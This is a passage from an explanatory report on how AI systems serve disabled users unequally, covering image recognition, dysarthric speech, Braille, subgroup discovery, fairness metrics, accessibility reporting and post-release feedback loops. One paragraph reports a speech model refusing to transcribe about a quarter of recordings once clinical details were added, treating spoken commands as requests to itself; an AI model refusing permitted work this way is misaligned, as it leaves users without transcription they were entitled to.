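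Here p is the probability that CLIP is right, and each feature is 1 if the photograph has it and 0 if not. The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The terms that multiply two features show whether blur, for example, does more damage when the object is a guide cane. The table gives the results as average changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Problem | ORBIT | VizWiz |
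|---|---|---|
| Blur | −11 | −1 |
| Rotated view | −9 | −8 |
| Object partly hidden | −9 | −14 |
| Poor lighting | −23 | −8 |

With photo quality held fixed, accuracy was still 29 points lower for objects that only blind people use. Most quality problems did not lower accuracy more for these objects than for ordinary ones. For example, hiding part of the object lowered accuracy by 9 points for ordinary objects and by 7 for those that only blind people use. Poor photographs and unfamiliar objects are therefore largely separate problems, and a developer who fixes one will still need to fix the other.

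A regression can easily mislead because it can control only for features that somebody has labelled. In ORBIT, bad framing appeared to improve accuracy because nobody had labelled the camera's distance from the object. The people filming had been instructed to start close to the object and then move away, so the badly framed images were also the close-ups, which are easier to recognise. In VizWiz, where nobody gave such instructions, bad framing lowered accuracy.

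The wording of labels also affected accuracy. Blind people often describe objects by touch, and CLIP was 7.1 points less accurate when the label gave an object's material ("plastic cup") than when it gave a colour ("yellow mug"). The captions mentioned colours about four times as often as materials.

Faults like these can spread to other products. DALL-E 2, an image generator that used CLIP, drew the requested object in 74 of 80 images when asked for ordinary objects, but in only 18 of 80 when asked for disability objects.

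### Newer models and flawed photographs

In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) tested four newer models on 1,859 VizWiz photographs of household products. They kept only photographs in which people could identify the product, then checked by hand whether each model's description had the product, brand and variety right.

| Model | No flaws | At least one flaw | Several flaws |
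|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 74.9% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 71.7% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

Llama and Molmo scored almost the same on good photographs, but Llama scored eight points higher on flawed ones. Someone choosing between them for a blind user would miss this difference if they tested only good photographs.

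Garg and colleagues also used logistic regression and found that blur cut the odds of a right answer by 88%. When accuracy is high, a large drop in the odds can mean a much smaller drop in accuracy. For GPT-4.1 and a simple package, the odds fell from about 38 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1, so accuracy fell from 97% to 82%. Reports should give the accuracy percentages, because readers could mistake an 88% cut in the odds for almost total failure.

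This study compared blind people's good photographs with their bad ones, not with web images, so it can't show whether the 15-point gap has closed. Today's best models are also much better than the four it tested. But the study does show that poor photographs remained a problem long after CLIP, even when a person could see the information in them.

### Changing only the training data

The caption counts are suggestive, but rare objects may be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as looking like something more common. Changing the data while keeping the model the same is a better test of whether training data causes a failure.

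Jangra, Gawane and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Braille*, did this with 259 real photographs of Braille. In 215 of them, the Braille spelled words out letter by letter. GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, transcribed 54% of these without error, and no other general model exceeded 11% without extra tools. Claude Code, which could crop and enlarge the images, reached 88%, but it took about three minutes and cost over 50 cents per image.

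Jangra and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on computer-generated pictures of Braille. When trained on pictures from an earlier project, it got 96% right on other pictures of the same kind but 3% on the real photographs. The same model got 87% of the real photographs right after training on their own set of about 277,000 pictures. To make this set, they matched the dots and spacing to real Braille, added blur and uneven lighting, and scrambled the letters in a quarter of the texts so the model could not succeed by guessing words.

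The model's design was therefore not the obstacle. The two sets differed in several ways, so we can't tell which difference mattered most. A developer who tested only on synthetic pictures would have seen 96% and released a Braille reader that almost never worked. The real photographs came from websites and books rather than from blind users, so the 87% may not hold for photographs that blind people take.

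### Searching for groups that nobody named

All these comparisons started with a suspected cause. If a system fails people for a reason nobody has thought of, testers can search for groups of similar cases with unusually high error rates.

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tried this on a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They used CLIP to turn each X-ray into a list of numbers and added the model's prediction to the list. A clustering program sorted X-rays with similar lists into 15 groups. The researchers formed the groups on one set of images and measured accuracy on another 22,281. They then checked which recorded traits, such as age, sex or the angle of the X-ray, were unusually common in each group.

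Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded traits. In one discovered group, which contained many men with a high body mass index, the model detected only about 10% of the enlarged hearts. Another group had many patients with pacemakers.

The method itself produces part of this wider range. Because the program used the model's predictions to form the groups, it tended to put X-rays with positive predictions together. In the least accurate group, the model predicted an enlarged heart for almost everyone, so it caught 98% of real cases but also wrongly flagged 98% of healthy patients. That is a real failure, but one would expect groups formed this way to differ more than men and women do.

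Some differences between groups remained unexplained. For example, two groups had similar recorded traits, but the model found 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that specialists look for a shared feature in the images from such groups, and that hospitals send similar cases to a human in the meantime.

A speech company could sort its recordings in the same way and listen to the cluster its system handles worst. It might find that these speakers pause for several seconds in mid-sentence, whatever their diagnosis. As with any surprising gap, the company should then test new people who speak that way. It also needs to describe the group in terms users recognise, so that they can find the results that apply to them.

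### When groups differ in ways that affect accuracy

A gap doesn't always mean the model treats one group worse. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible predictor will usually be more accurate for some groups than others, because some groups have more cases that are hard to predict.

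GPT-4.1's accuracy is 98.5% on good product photographs and 74.9% on flawed ones. If these rates were the same for everybody, and 10% of group A's photographs and 50% of group B's had flaws, overall accuracy would be 96.1% for A and 86.7% for B. The gap would be 9.4 points, even though the app is equally accurate for both groups on photographs of the same quality.

Pfohl and colleagues suggest a check for this. Testers choose a trait that might explain the gap, here photograph quality, and calculate:

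T(g) = accuracy for group g − accuracy for all users, reweighted to match group g's mix of the trait

For group B, the second figure is 86.7%, the accuracy everyone would have if half of all photographs had flaws. B's actual accuracy is the same, so T is zero and photograph quality explains the gap. If B's actual accuracy were 80%, T would be −6.7 points, and testers would have to look for another cause.

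But explaining a gap doesn't excuse it. People could still identify the products in Garg and colleagues' flawed photographs, so a better model could help group B a great deal. Pfohl and colleagues warn that a badly trained model can pass this check as easily as the best possible one. The result also depends on which trait testers choose. If they matched speakers by severity of dysarthria, much of the difference between speakers with cerebral palsy and those with Parkinson's disease might disappear, but a speaker with cerebral palsy would still get the same poor transcript.

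The check is more useful for choosing a remedy. If the same information leads to the same outcome in every group, adding group membership to an ideal model's inputs won't improve its predictions; otherwise, it may. Pfohl and colleagues tried both cases on US census data. For predicting whether people had public health insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved the results for nearly every group, and matching people on their other traits did not generally explain the gaps between groups. For predicting income, adding race and ethnicity helped less, and matching explained more of the gaps.

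### Telling a model about the speaker

Moure and colleagues tried a similar remedy in speech research, giving ten models the speaker's diagnosis or a full clinical profile, but neither helped reliably. The diagnosis alone lowered Qwen3-Omni's error rate by 2.0 points for speakers with cerebral palsy but raised it by 1.0 point for those with Parkinson's disease. It slightly raised the error rate of Mistral's Voxtral-Small in all four groups.

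To find out why, they replaced the profile with other text of about the same length. The table gives Voxtral-Small's word error rates.

| Text given with the recording | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 13.9% |
| General instructions on transcribing | 15.3% |
| Unrelated text | 17.0% |
| The speaker's own clinical profile | 18.9% |
| The profile of someone with a different diagnosis | 19.0% |

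The wrong profile did no more harm than the right one, so the model was not using the clinical details. A developer who had tested only the correct profile might have concluded that the details were inaccurate and spent money on better ones.

Google's Gemma-4-12B failed in a different way. With clinical information in its instructions, it refused to transcribe about 24% of the recordings, up from 2.4%. It often treated a spoken command as a request to itself and declined to carry it out. Such commands are among the most important sentences for someone who uses a recogniser to control their home.

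### Retraining, and two measures that disagree

Retraining worked much better. Moure and colleagues divided the 437 speakers into five sets. They trained Voxtral-Small on four sets and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this with each of the other sets, so that every speaker's recordings were tested on a version that had not been trained on that speaker's voice. The overall error rate fell from 13.9% to 6.7%.

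| Diagnosis | Before | After | Fewer errors per 100 words | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 7.5% | 3.7% | 3.8 | 51% |
| ALS | 18.3% | 5.9% | 12.4 | 68% |
| Down syndrome | 25.7% | 15.2% | 10.5 | 41% |
| Cerebral palsy | 34.7% | 18.0% | 16.7 | 48% |

Retraining reduced the difference in error rates between speakers with cerebral palsy and those with Parkinson's disease from 27.2 points to 14.3. But the ratio of their error rates rose from 4.6 to 4.9, because retraining removed a slightly larger share of errors for speakers with Parkinson's disease. A company would therefore have nearly met a promise to halve the difference, but would have failed to meet a promise to reduce the ratio.

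For users, the difference is a better guide than the ratio. Speakers with cerebral palsy now get 17 fewer errors per 100 words, every group is better off, and the small rise in the ratio could be due to chance. The ratio does show that retraining did not cut errors by a larger proportion for the group that needed it most. At an error rate of 18%, conversation would still be harder for them than it was for Condado at 12.4%. The 21 most severe recordings still had an error rate of 62%.

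Retraining removed nearly half the errors for speakers with cerebral palsy, which it could not have done if these recordings had contained too little information. Much of the original gap therefore came from what the model had learned.

The version that Moure and colleagues retrained with clinical profiles, mentioned earlier, had an overall error rate of 6.6%, not significantly different from the 6.7% without clinical information. They report that the profiles lowered the error rate by 12 points on the hardest recordings but raised it slightly on easy ones. They calculate that using profiles only for hard recordings would lower the overall rate to 6.0%.

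Regression to the mean could produce much of this pattern, because a recording counted as hard if the version without profiles had made many errors on it. A fairer test would sort the recordings by a third system's errors. For Voxtral-Small, a profile from the wrong speaker also worked as well as one from the right speaker. In any case, a phone app can't yet apply the rule, because it doesn't have the correct transcript it would need to identify the hard recordings.

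### Adapting a model to one person

Retraining on a group still leaves out people who are unlike the rest of the group. Personalisation uses examples from the individual, as Condado did with his own recordings. Moure and colleagues cite a system built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that reached an error rate of about 5% when given a few examples of the same person's speech. That system was tested on different recordings, so its error rate is not directly comparable with their 6.7%.

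Massiceti and colleagues tried something similar with CLIP. They gave it five pictures of each object, averaged the numbers it produced for them, and matched each new photograph to the nearest average. They also replaced each short label with a description written by GPT-4. The table shows the results of the better of two ways of doing this.

| Method | Object alone: disability | Object alone: ordinary | Gap | Cluttered: disability | Cluttered: ordinary | Gap |
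|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short label | 41.8% | 58.9% | 17.1 | 25.8% | 50.9% | 25.1 |
| GPT-4 description | 50.1% | 57.0% | 6.9 | 34.2% | 49.4% | 15.2 |
| Five pictures | 86.2% | 88.3% | 2.1 | 54.5% | 69.1% | 14.6 |

Five pictures almost closed the gap when the object was alone. In cluttered scenes, which are closer to daily life, a gap of nearly 15 points remained, and even 40 pictures did not remove it. The gap alone is not enough to judge a remedy, though. In the last two rows, the gap in cluttered scenes was almost the same with and without pictures, but accuracy was about 20 points higher with them for both kinds of object.

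A developer can supply some examples for everybody, such as photographs of a common guide cane, but only the user can film their own keys. For speech, the user has to do most of the work, and people who tire easily when speaking may not finish. Suppose a recogniser has an error rate of 30% for a group, falling to 12% for those who complete an hour of recording. If four in ten complete it, the group's average is 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 30 = 22.8%, but a report that covers only the people who finished would show 12%.

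Testers should therefore include everyone who was offered personalisation and report how many completed it. They should also test again some months later, at least for conditions such as ALS, in which speech gets worse over time and an old model may no longer fit.

### Training for the worst-served group

Developers can also change what training tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimises the average error, in which each group counts in proportion to its size. Worst-group training, for which a common method is groupDRO, minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

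ordinary training: minimise the sum over groups of share(g) × error(g)

worst-group training: minimise the highest error(g)

In this invented example, group B makes up a tenth of the users, and a developer can choose between three versions of a recogniser.

| Version | Error for group A | Error for group B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 30% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 7% | 18% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 12% | 29% | 13.7% |

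Ordinary training favours version 1. Worst-group training favours version 2, and many people would also prefer it because B gains 12 points and A loses only 2. But if version 2 didn't exist, worst-group training would favour version 3, in which A loses 7 points and B gains 1. Such a trade-off is most likely when B's recordings are so unclear that no model could do much better on them. A developer can avoid it by limiting how much any group may lose.

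Bissoto and colleagues tried groupDRO on their X-ray model. In training, they used labels for which images belonged to the discovered group with many pacemakers, but not for which patients had one. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on patients with and without an enlarged heart) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on pacemaker cases. They had pacemaker labels for only 200 test images, so a rise this small could be due to chance. The idea deserves a larger test because it could let a speech company improve results for a badly served group without asking its customers for a diagnosis.

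### Closing a gap by making some users worse off

Version 3 narrows the gap mainly by making more errors for the people the system already serves well. Philosophers who reject equality as an aim ask how a change can be an improvement in any way if it benefits nobody, which is known as the levelling-down objection.

The GPT-4 descriptions in the CLIP study did a little of this. When the object was alone, the gap shrank by 10.2 points. Of these, 8.3 came from better recognition of disability objects and 1.9 from worse recognition of ordinary ones. Anyone who reports that a gap has shrunk should divide the change in this way:

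reduction in gap = gain for the worse-served group + loss for the better-served group

Prioritarians reply, as described earlier, that equality was never the aim, so a gap only shows where to look. Pfohl and colleagues' argument supports this view, because if a gap remains when every group has the best possible model, the only way to close it is to give somebody a worse one.

Egalitarians can answer that equality is one value among several, so they can accept that levelling down makes things fairer and still oppose it because the loss of accuracy matters more. On this view, the CLIP descriptions may be acceptable because somebody benefits. They lower accuracy by 1.9 points for ordinary objects but raise it by 8.3 points for disability objects. However, blind people also need to recognise ordinary objects, probably more often. If an app's users photograph ordinary objects more than about four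 times as often as disability objects, the descriptions will increase the total number of errors.

Equal accuracy matters more when people compete. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by automatic transcripts of recorded interviews. If a new version improves the transcripts of everyone except applicants with dysarthria, those applicants fall in the ranking even though their own transcripts have not changed. The gap itself harms them, so they could be better off if the system were less accurate for everyone else, though it would be better for the employer to have a person listen to the recordings. By contrast, a blind person reading a medicine label is not affected by how accurate the system is for other people.

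Withdrawing a system also closes the gap, but this is levelling down only if nobody benefits. For example, callers with dysarthria benefit if a bank replaces its voice menu with human operators.

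## Writing the report, and judging one

A developer who has measured a difference, looked for its cause and tested a remedy still has to report the findings so that users, buyers and other researchers can act on them. Model cards already have sections for intended uses, test data and results by group. A report on assistive AI also needs to cover what help people would have without the system and which group it helps least.

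### What to put in the report

1. Intended users and task. Describe who will use the system and for what, and whether it adds to their existing help or replaces it.
2. The alternative. Name the best help these people would otherwise have, and give results for it on the same tasks.
3. The groups. Give the traits, scales and cut-offs that define each group, and explain who chose them and when.
4. People and trials. Give both numbers for every group, as well as the number of people who dropped out.
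5. Results. For each group, give the result with the system, the result with the alternative and the difference, all with 95% intervals. Count refusals separately from wrong answers.
6. The least-helped group. Name it in the summary at the top. If the data can't show which group it is, admit that there.
7. Known causes. Separate the causes that someone has tested from those that are only suspected.
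8. Groups not tested. List them by name.
9. When not to rely on the system. Name the tasks and users, and suggest what to use instead.
10. Date and version. Give the exact version, its settings and the date of the test, and keep a log of corrections.

Much of this takes little extra work once the test is over. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine facts that every audit should disclose, none of which requires the organisation to obtain more demographic data. These facts matter because regulators and buyers usually see the report but not the code behind it. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 25 papers about evaluating AI, adds who ran the test, what access they had to the system and who reviewed their work. For chatbots and other generative models, *Position* (2026) adds the wording of the prompts, how much the results vary between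 runs and how often the model refuses.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a good example of a correction log. A system card is a long report an AI company publishes when it releases a model. OpenAI published this one on 3 September 2026 and corrected the model's scores on a health test 19 days later, explaining that it had set up the original test wrongly. Someone who had copied the first scores could see from the log that they were out of date.

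### A specimen

This example covers the largest version of Whisper, used as an aid for people with dysarthria. The figures come from the tests described earlier, by Moure and colleagues and by Alsayegh and Masood. The last column marks what the data cannot support.

| Part | Entry | What the data cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Users and task | Adults with dysarthria who speak US English and want to show other people their words as text | Claims about live conversation, because the speakers recorded set phrases and answers to questions |
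| Alternative | Not measured | Any figure for benefit |
| Groups | Diagnosis; the recordings lean towards more severe speech | Results by race, sex or age, which the Speech Accessibility Project releases only as totals |
| People and recordings | Parkinson's disease: 249 people, 7,504 recordings. ALS: 70 and 1,594. Down syndrome: 21 and 358. Cerebral palsy: 97 and 1,762 | A precise figure for Down syndrome |
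| Word error rate | Parkinson's disease 8.3%, ALS 18.2%, Down syndrome 26.0%, cerebral palsy 34.8%, overall 14.4%. In a separate test of four people with severe dysarthria, 53% (95% interval 34% to 73%) | Intervals for the four diagnoses, which require each speaker's own average |
| Summary | Whisper makes the most errors for people with cerebral palsy, about one word in three. Nobody knows which group it helps least | Naming a least-helped group |
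| Causes | Probably too little similar speech in training. Retraining cut one man's error rate from about 30% to 12.4% | How much of the gap comes from the test itself, since people with Down syndrome read simpler sentences |
| Not tested | People who have had a stroke; children; speakers of other languages, apart from a few individuals | Any claim about these groups |
| When not to rely on it | Emergency calls, doses of medicine and legal documents, unless someone who knows what the speaker meant checks the text | An error rate that would be safe for these tasks |
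| Date and version | Whisper large-v3, released in November 2023, with no extra training. Results published in 2025 and 2026 | Claims about newer models, or apps that modify this one |

The specimen's worst gap is that it doesn't show how well strangers understand the speakers without Whisper. Testers could measure this by asking people who don't know the speakers to transcribe the same recordings, as eight strangers did for the Czech teenager. Whisper's error rate is four times as high for a person with cerebral palsy as for a person with Parkinson's disease, but without this comparison we can't tell which of them gains more from using it.

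The figure for Down syndrome, which comes from 21 people, is also less precise than it looks. If the standard deviation of their individual averages is between 12 and 20 points, the range used earlier for planning a test, the interval is roughly ±5 to ±9 points. At ±9, testers couldn't be confident that Whisper does better for people with Down syndrome than for those with cerebral palsy.

### Questions to ask about someone else's report

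Most readers will judge far more reports than they write. These seven questions catch the most common faults.

| Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| How well does the system work for people like me or my clients? | Only an average |
| How many people were in each group? | Percentages without counts, or a count of recordings but not of people |
| Why these groups? | Broad groups that combine people with very different results |
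| Better than what? | A favourable baseline, such as no help at all or last year's product |
| Which version, and when? | No date, or a version that is no longer on sale |
| Who is missing? | No list of untested groups, dropouts or discarded recordings |
| Who ran the test, and can anyone repeat it? | Only the seller, on private data |

An average rules out surprisingly little. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for the worst result that could lie behind one:

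lowest possible result for a group = 1 − (1 − overall result) / group's share of the test

One product for reading chest X-rays detected an average of 84% of real cases across the collected studies, and women made up 47% of the patients. If all the missed cases were in women, the figure for women could be as low as 1 − 0.16 / 0.47, or 66%. For a group that made up 14% of patients, it could be zero.

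A group's error rate can be no higher than the overall rate divided by the group's share of the data. Speakers with cerebral palsy contributed 15.7% of the recordings in the specimen. Someone who knew only that share and Whisper's overall rate of 14.4% could conclude that the rate for these speakers was at most 92% (14.4 / 0.157), which is too high a limit to help in choosing a tool.

Merging groups can hide most of a gap. In the specimen, the diagnoses with the lowest and highest error rates are 26.5 points apart. Parkinson's disease and cerebral palsy both affect movement, so a company could combine them as "movement disorders" and put ALS and Down syndrome under "other conditions". The error rates would then be 13.3% and 19.6%, a gap of only 6.3 points, and cerebral palsy would be in the group with the better result. Since every figure would still be correct, a reader who suspects merging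 should ask for the results for the original groups.

The baseline can matter just as much. The recogniser built for the Czech teenager had a character error rate of 56.5%, about 61 points lower than strangers' and 14 points lower than the average of the teenager's four assistants, but higher than the best assistant's. A seller would naturally cite the comparison with strangers, but the right comparison for the teenager depends on who is usually with them.

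A report can pass all seven questions and still describe a poor product. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) checked 500 models and found only a weak link between how fully developers documented a model and how well it performed. Good documentation helps readers judge a system, but they still have to look at the results.

### How often published reports pass

Reports on general-purpose models mostly fail the first question. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored what developers published when they released 186 models, the latest from the third quarter of 2025. Each release got a score from 0 to 3 on each of seven topics, with 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results, and 3 for results with enough detail to understand or repeat the test.

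Of the 186 releases, 121 (65%) scored zero on differences in performance between groups. The other 65 averaged about 2, so developers who tested for differences usually gave figures but said little about their method. Differences between languages count in this category, so even a high score doesn't mean anyone tested disabled users. The scorers would also have recorded any developer who admitted to not having done an evaluation, but they found none.

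Reuel and colleagues also scored 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. Across all seven topics, outside evaluations averaged 2.64, compared with 0.77 for developers' own reports. This comparison exaggerates the difference in quality, because a developer who skips a topic scores zero, while an outsider who skips it publishes nothing and isn't counted. But outsiders also scored higher than the developers who did report differences between groups, who averaged 2, so a reader who has both kinds of report should generally start with the outside evaluation.

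Academic papers rarely measure these differences either. Yfantidou, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *(Un)fair devices*, reviewed research on phones, smartwatches and other personal devices, and have since extended the review to papers from 2018 to 2025. They searched a leading journal for papers that used machine learning and contained words such as "fair", "bias" or "equal". Of the 957 papers they found, 89 (9%) measured whether results differed by at least one trait, such as age, gender, race, language or disability. Those 89 were about 5% of all the papers the journal published in those years. Across six journals and conferences in 2022, 27 of 668 papers (4%) did so.

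This test was easy to pass, since one trait was enough. Yet three quarters of the 89 papers reported no attempt to reduce unfairness, whether or not they had found any. Yfantidou and colleagues suggest that this is partly because many papers present early prototypes, whose designers put performance first. That is a fair excuse for a prototype, but a company that turns one into a product will start without the fairness results it needs.

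Model cards look somewhat better, at least on paper:

- *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found some discussion of bias or ethics in 35% of the documentation it examined. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, the most popular models were no better documented than the rest.
- *What's documented in AI?* (2024) covered 32,000 cards on the same site. Only 37.8% of the completed evaluation sections described the test data. Hugging Face's own research had found that developers struggled most with the sections on limitations and uses, which are the ones a disabled user most needs.
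- *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 cards. Over 90% described the model's design, its test measures and the computing power it needed, while about 60% covered bias and fairness, often superficially.

The rise from 35% to 60% doesn't prove that practice has improved, because the samples and the scoring differed. A sentence such as "this model may be biased" can also count as coverage, even though it gives no results for any group.

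Medical AI has had the most audits. Walston and colleagues reviewed published studies of radiology products on the market. Three other audits examined the public summaries of FDA-authorised devices: *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, and *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* did the same for Japan.

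| Audit | Documents | What the auditors looked for | Number that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walston and colleagues | 545 studies of radiology AI | Results by sex, age or race, with patient numbers | 77 (14%) |
| Windecker and colleagues | 505 FDA summaries that mention a clinical study | Any information by sex | 145 (29%) |
| Windecker and colleagues | The same 505 summaries | Any information by age | 117 (23%) |
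| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691 devices cleared from 1995 to 2023 | An assessment of bias | 60 (9%) |
| *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* | 168 devices authorised in 2024 | Patients' race or ethnicity | About 26 (15.5%) |
| *Scoping review* | 20 radiology products in Japan | Results by age, sex or ethnicity | 0 |

Even reports that give results by group often leave out the number of people in each group. Of the 67 radiology studies that gave accuracy for separate age groups, 27 didn't say how many patients were in each. Only eight of the 545 studies gave both patient numbers and results by race or ethnicity. Neither more recent studies nor those the manufacturer had paid for were clearly more likely to report results by group.

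In Japan, the makers of three products published separate results for different scanner brands. One system detected 65% of lung nodules on one brand and 69% on another. These companies evidently saw the value of breaking down an average, but they didn't do it for patient groups.

The FDA audits cover devices authorised before January 2025, when the agency's draft guidance recommended reporting results by subgroup, so newer summaries may be better. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the FDA's list had grown to 1,614 authorisations by June 2026, about 700 more than Windecker and colleagues examined. The medical audits also concentrated on age, sex and race, so they can't show how often makers report results for disabled patients.

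### What leading laboratories publish about disabled users

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) is more than 200 pages long. Its contents list includes political bias, elections, mental health, healthcare and performance in different languages, but has no heading for accessibility or for people with sensory, speech or motor disabilities. One listed test, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes, including stereotypes about disabled people, but it doesn't measure how useful the model is to disabled people, such as blind users.

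The vision tests in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra measure whether the model responds safely to forbidden requests that include images, not whether it can read a blurred label. The same card gives separate results for users under 18 in six areas, such as self-harm and eating disorders, so OpenAI is willing to test and report on one group of users when it thinks they face particular risks. The same reasoning would support a section on blind people, who may act on a dose the model has misread.

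Many blind people already use general models to describe images, so a company can easily foresee this use, even if it can reasonably say that it can't foresee every use. A laboratory could start with a few hundred photographs taken by blind people and publish separate results for the clear and flawed ones, as Garg and colleagues did.

### Are these reports only for show?

A company can fill in every heading in a report without changing anything. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* makes a similar objection about medical devices, arguing that even a summary with results by group may not explain who benefits, who bears the burdens, who has to deal with any harm, or how patients can challenge a decision and seek a remedy.

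Writers can partly address this by naming the person responsible for fixing problems and giving users a way to complain. Readers can also compare reports on successive versions. If the result for the worst-served group hasn't changed in three releases while the average has improved, the company is probably publishing the figure without acting on it. The figure is still useful in that case, because an average alone would have hidden the lack of progress.

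Another objection is that few people who want to dictate a message will open a 200-page system card. But the report can still help them if a speech therapist, a charity or a purchasing department reads it. This is a good reason to name the least-helped group on the first page, where a busy buyer will notice it.

The more serious problem is that the people concerned may be unable to read the report. Charts without text descriptions exclude blind readers, and terms such as "word error rate" exclude many others. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose the types of prompt that matter to them and see how the ranking of chatbots changes. Ten practitioners tried it, and their responses suggest that it helped them look beyond the overall ranking. A similar tool could let users look up results for their own diagnosis and severity. But Jung and colleagues' tool shows scores as coloured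 cells, with details that appear when the mouse hovers over them, so blind readers would need another version.

A plain summary is cheaper and would reach more people. For the specimen, it could read: "If you have cerebral palsy, Whisper may get about one word in three wrong. Nobody has tested it for people who have had a stroke. Try it with someone you trust before you depend on it." Developers should ask some of the intended readers to check the summary, and should offer it as text that a screen reader can read aloud.

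### Does publication change products?

The best evidence that publishing differences between user groups can help reduce them is the repeat of the Gender Shades audit. All three companies named in the first audit had narrowed their gaps by the second.

That evidence is limited. Amazon and Kairos were not measured in the first audit. The second audit used the same photographs as the first, so the companies could have improved more on pictures like these than on the ones their customers take. All five were also large or well-known firms selling a controversial product, with journalists watching. A small maker of communication aids might feel much less pressure, or might not have the money to respond.

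A fairer test would be to audit 20 products privately, publish the results for ten chosen at random, and test all 20 again a year later. If the ten with published results improved more, publication would be the likely reason. Users of the other ten would have to wait a year for results that might affect them, so the auditors should at least warn them about any dangerous failure.

Gender Shades is also evidence about outside audits, and reports written by developers may not have the same effect. A company can stop publishing its own results when they become embarrassing. Reuel and colleagues found that developers' reporting on bias had declined over time. Meta, for example, described its bias tests well for several early models but only vaguely for the latest one in the study. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that bias was "not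 a priority right now" and, given the political climate, "something we downplay". Another said that companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad.

Ten interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, but they suggest what might change them. One developer said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Buyers can create the first two incentives without a law. A university that buys captions for thousands of students could refuse to consider any product without results for deaf and hard-of-hearing users, and have some of its own students check those results before it signs a contract.

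## How unequal benefit becomes entrenched after release

Even a good report describes a system only as it was when it was tested. After release, some users give up on the system, employers change what other help they pay for, and developers build new products on the same model. Any of these changes can make permanent a gap between user groups that a developer could have closed. The evidence for these effects is uneven, and very little of it comes from assistive AI.

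| Mechanism | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Badly served users leave, so developers have less of their data | Theory; an experiment combined with simulation; field data on music listeners |
| Organisations withdraw human help | Warnings and anecdotes |
| Many products share one model's faults | Theory; experiments with mixed results |
| People can't get the tool, afford it or keep using it | Survey data on barriers; little on how many people give up |
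| Buyers choose by the average | Reasoning only |

### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled how a group can dwindle. Time moves in periods, such as months. In each one, some of a group's users leave and new ones arrive:

users next period = users now × share who stay + new arrivals

The higher a group's error rate, the fewer of its users stay. If the error rate doesn't change, the group stops growing once departures equal arrivals:

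long-run users = new arrivals / share who leave

Suppose 1,000 people start using a dictation app each month: 900 from Group A and 100 from Group B, whose speech the app recognises badly. Each month, 10% of Group A's users and 40% of Group B's users leave.

| Month | Users from A | Users from B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 1,710 | 160 | 8.6% |
| 5 | 3,686 | 231 | 5.9% |
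| 10 | 5,862 | 248 | 4.1% |
| Long run | 9,000 | 250 | 2.7% |

B still makes up 10% of the people who try the app, but only 2.7% of the people who use it. If the developer trains the next version on users' recordings, B's share of the training data falls too. If the new version then loses 9% of A's users a month and 50% of B's, A settles at 10,000 users and B at 200, or 2.0% of the total, which leaves even less of B's speech for training the version after that.

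Meanwhile, the average error rate falls. If the app's error rate is 10% for A and 40% for B, the average across users drops from 13% in the first month to 10.8% in the long run, although the app has not changed for anybody. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that a shrinking group counts for less in the overall figure.

Unequal benefit can develop even between groups that start out equal. In one of Hashimoto and colleagues' examples, a system uses a single number for everyone. Half the users want −1 and half want 1, and each user's loss is the squared distance from the number they want. A voice assistant with one setting for how long it waits during a pause would be similar. The midpoint treats both groups alike and minimises the average loss, but it is unstable. If chance moves the split from 50:50 to 52:48, the setting that minimises average loss moves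 slightly towards the larger group, and a few more of the smaller group leave. When the share of users who stay is e^(−loss), the difference in size between the groups grows by about 10% per period at first, and the setting eventually suits only one of them.

The model assumes that people leave because of errors, that new users keep arriving at the same rate, and that the developer retrains on current users' data. All three assumptions can fail for assistive AI. A person who can't type may keep using a poor recogniser because nothing else is available, so a group can stay the same size and still be badly served. If speech therapists stop recommending the app, fewer new users will arrive, and B will shrink faster than the model predicts. But developers can also train on recordings from paid volunteers, such as those in the Speech Accessibility Project, and those recordings remain available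 when customers leave.

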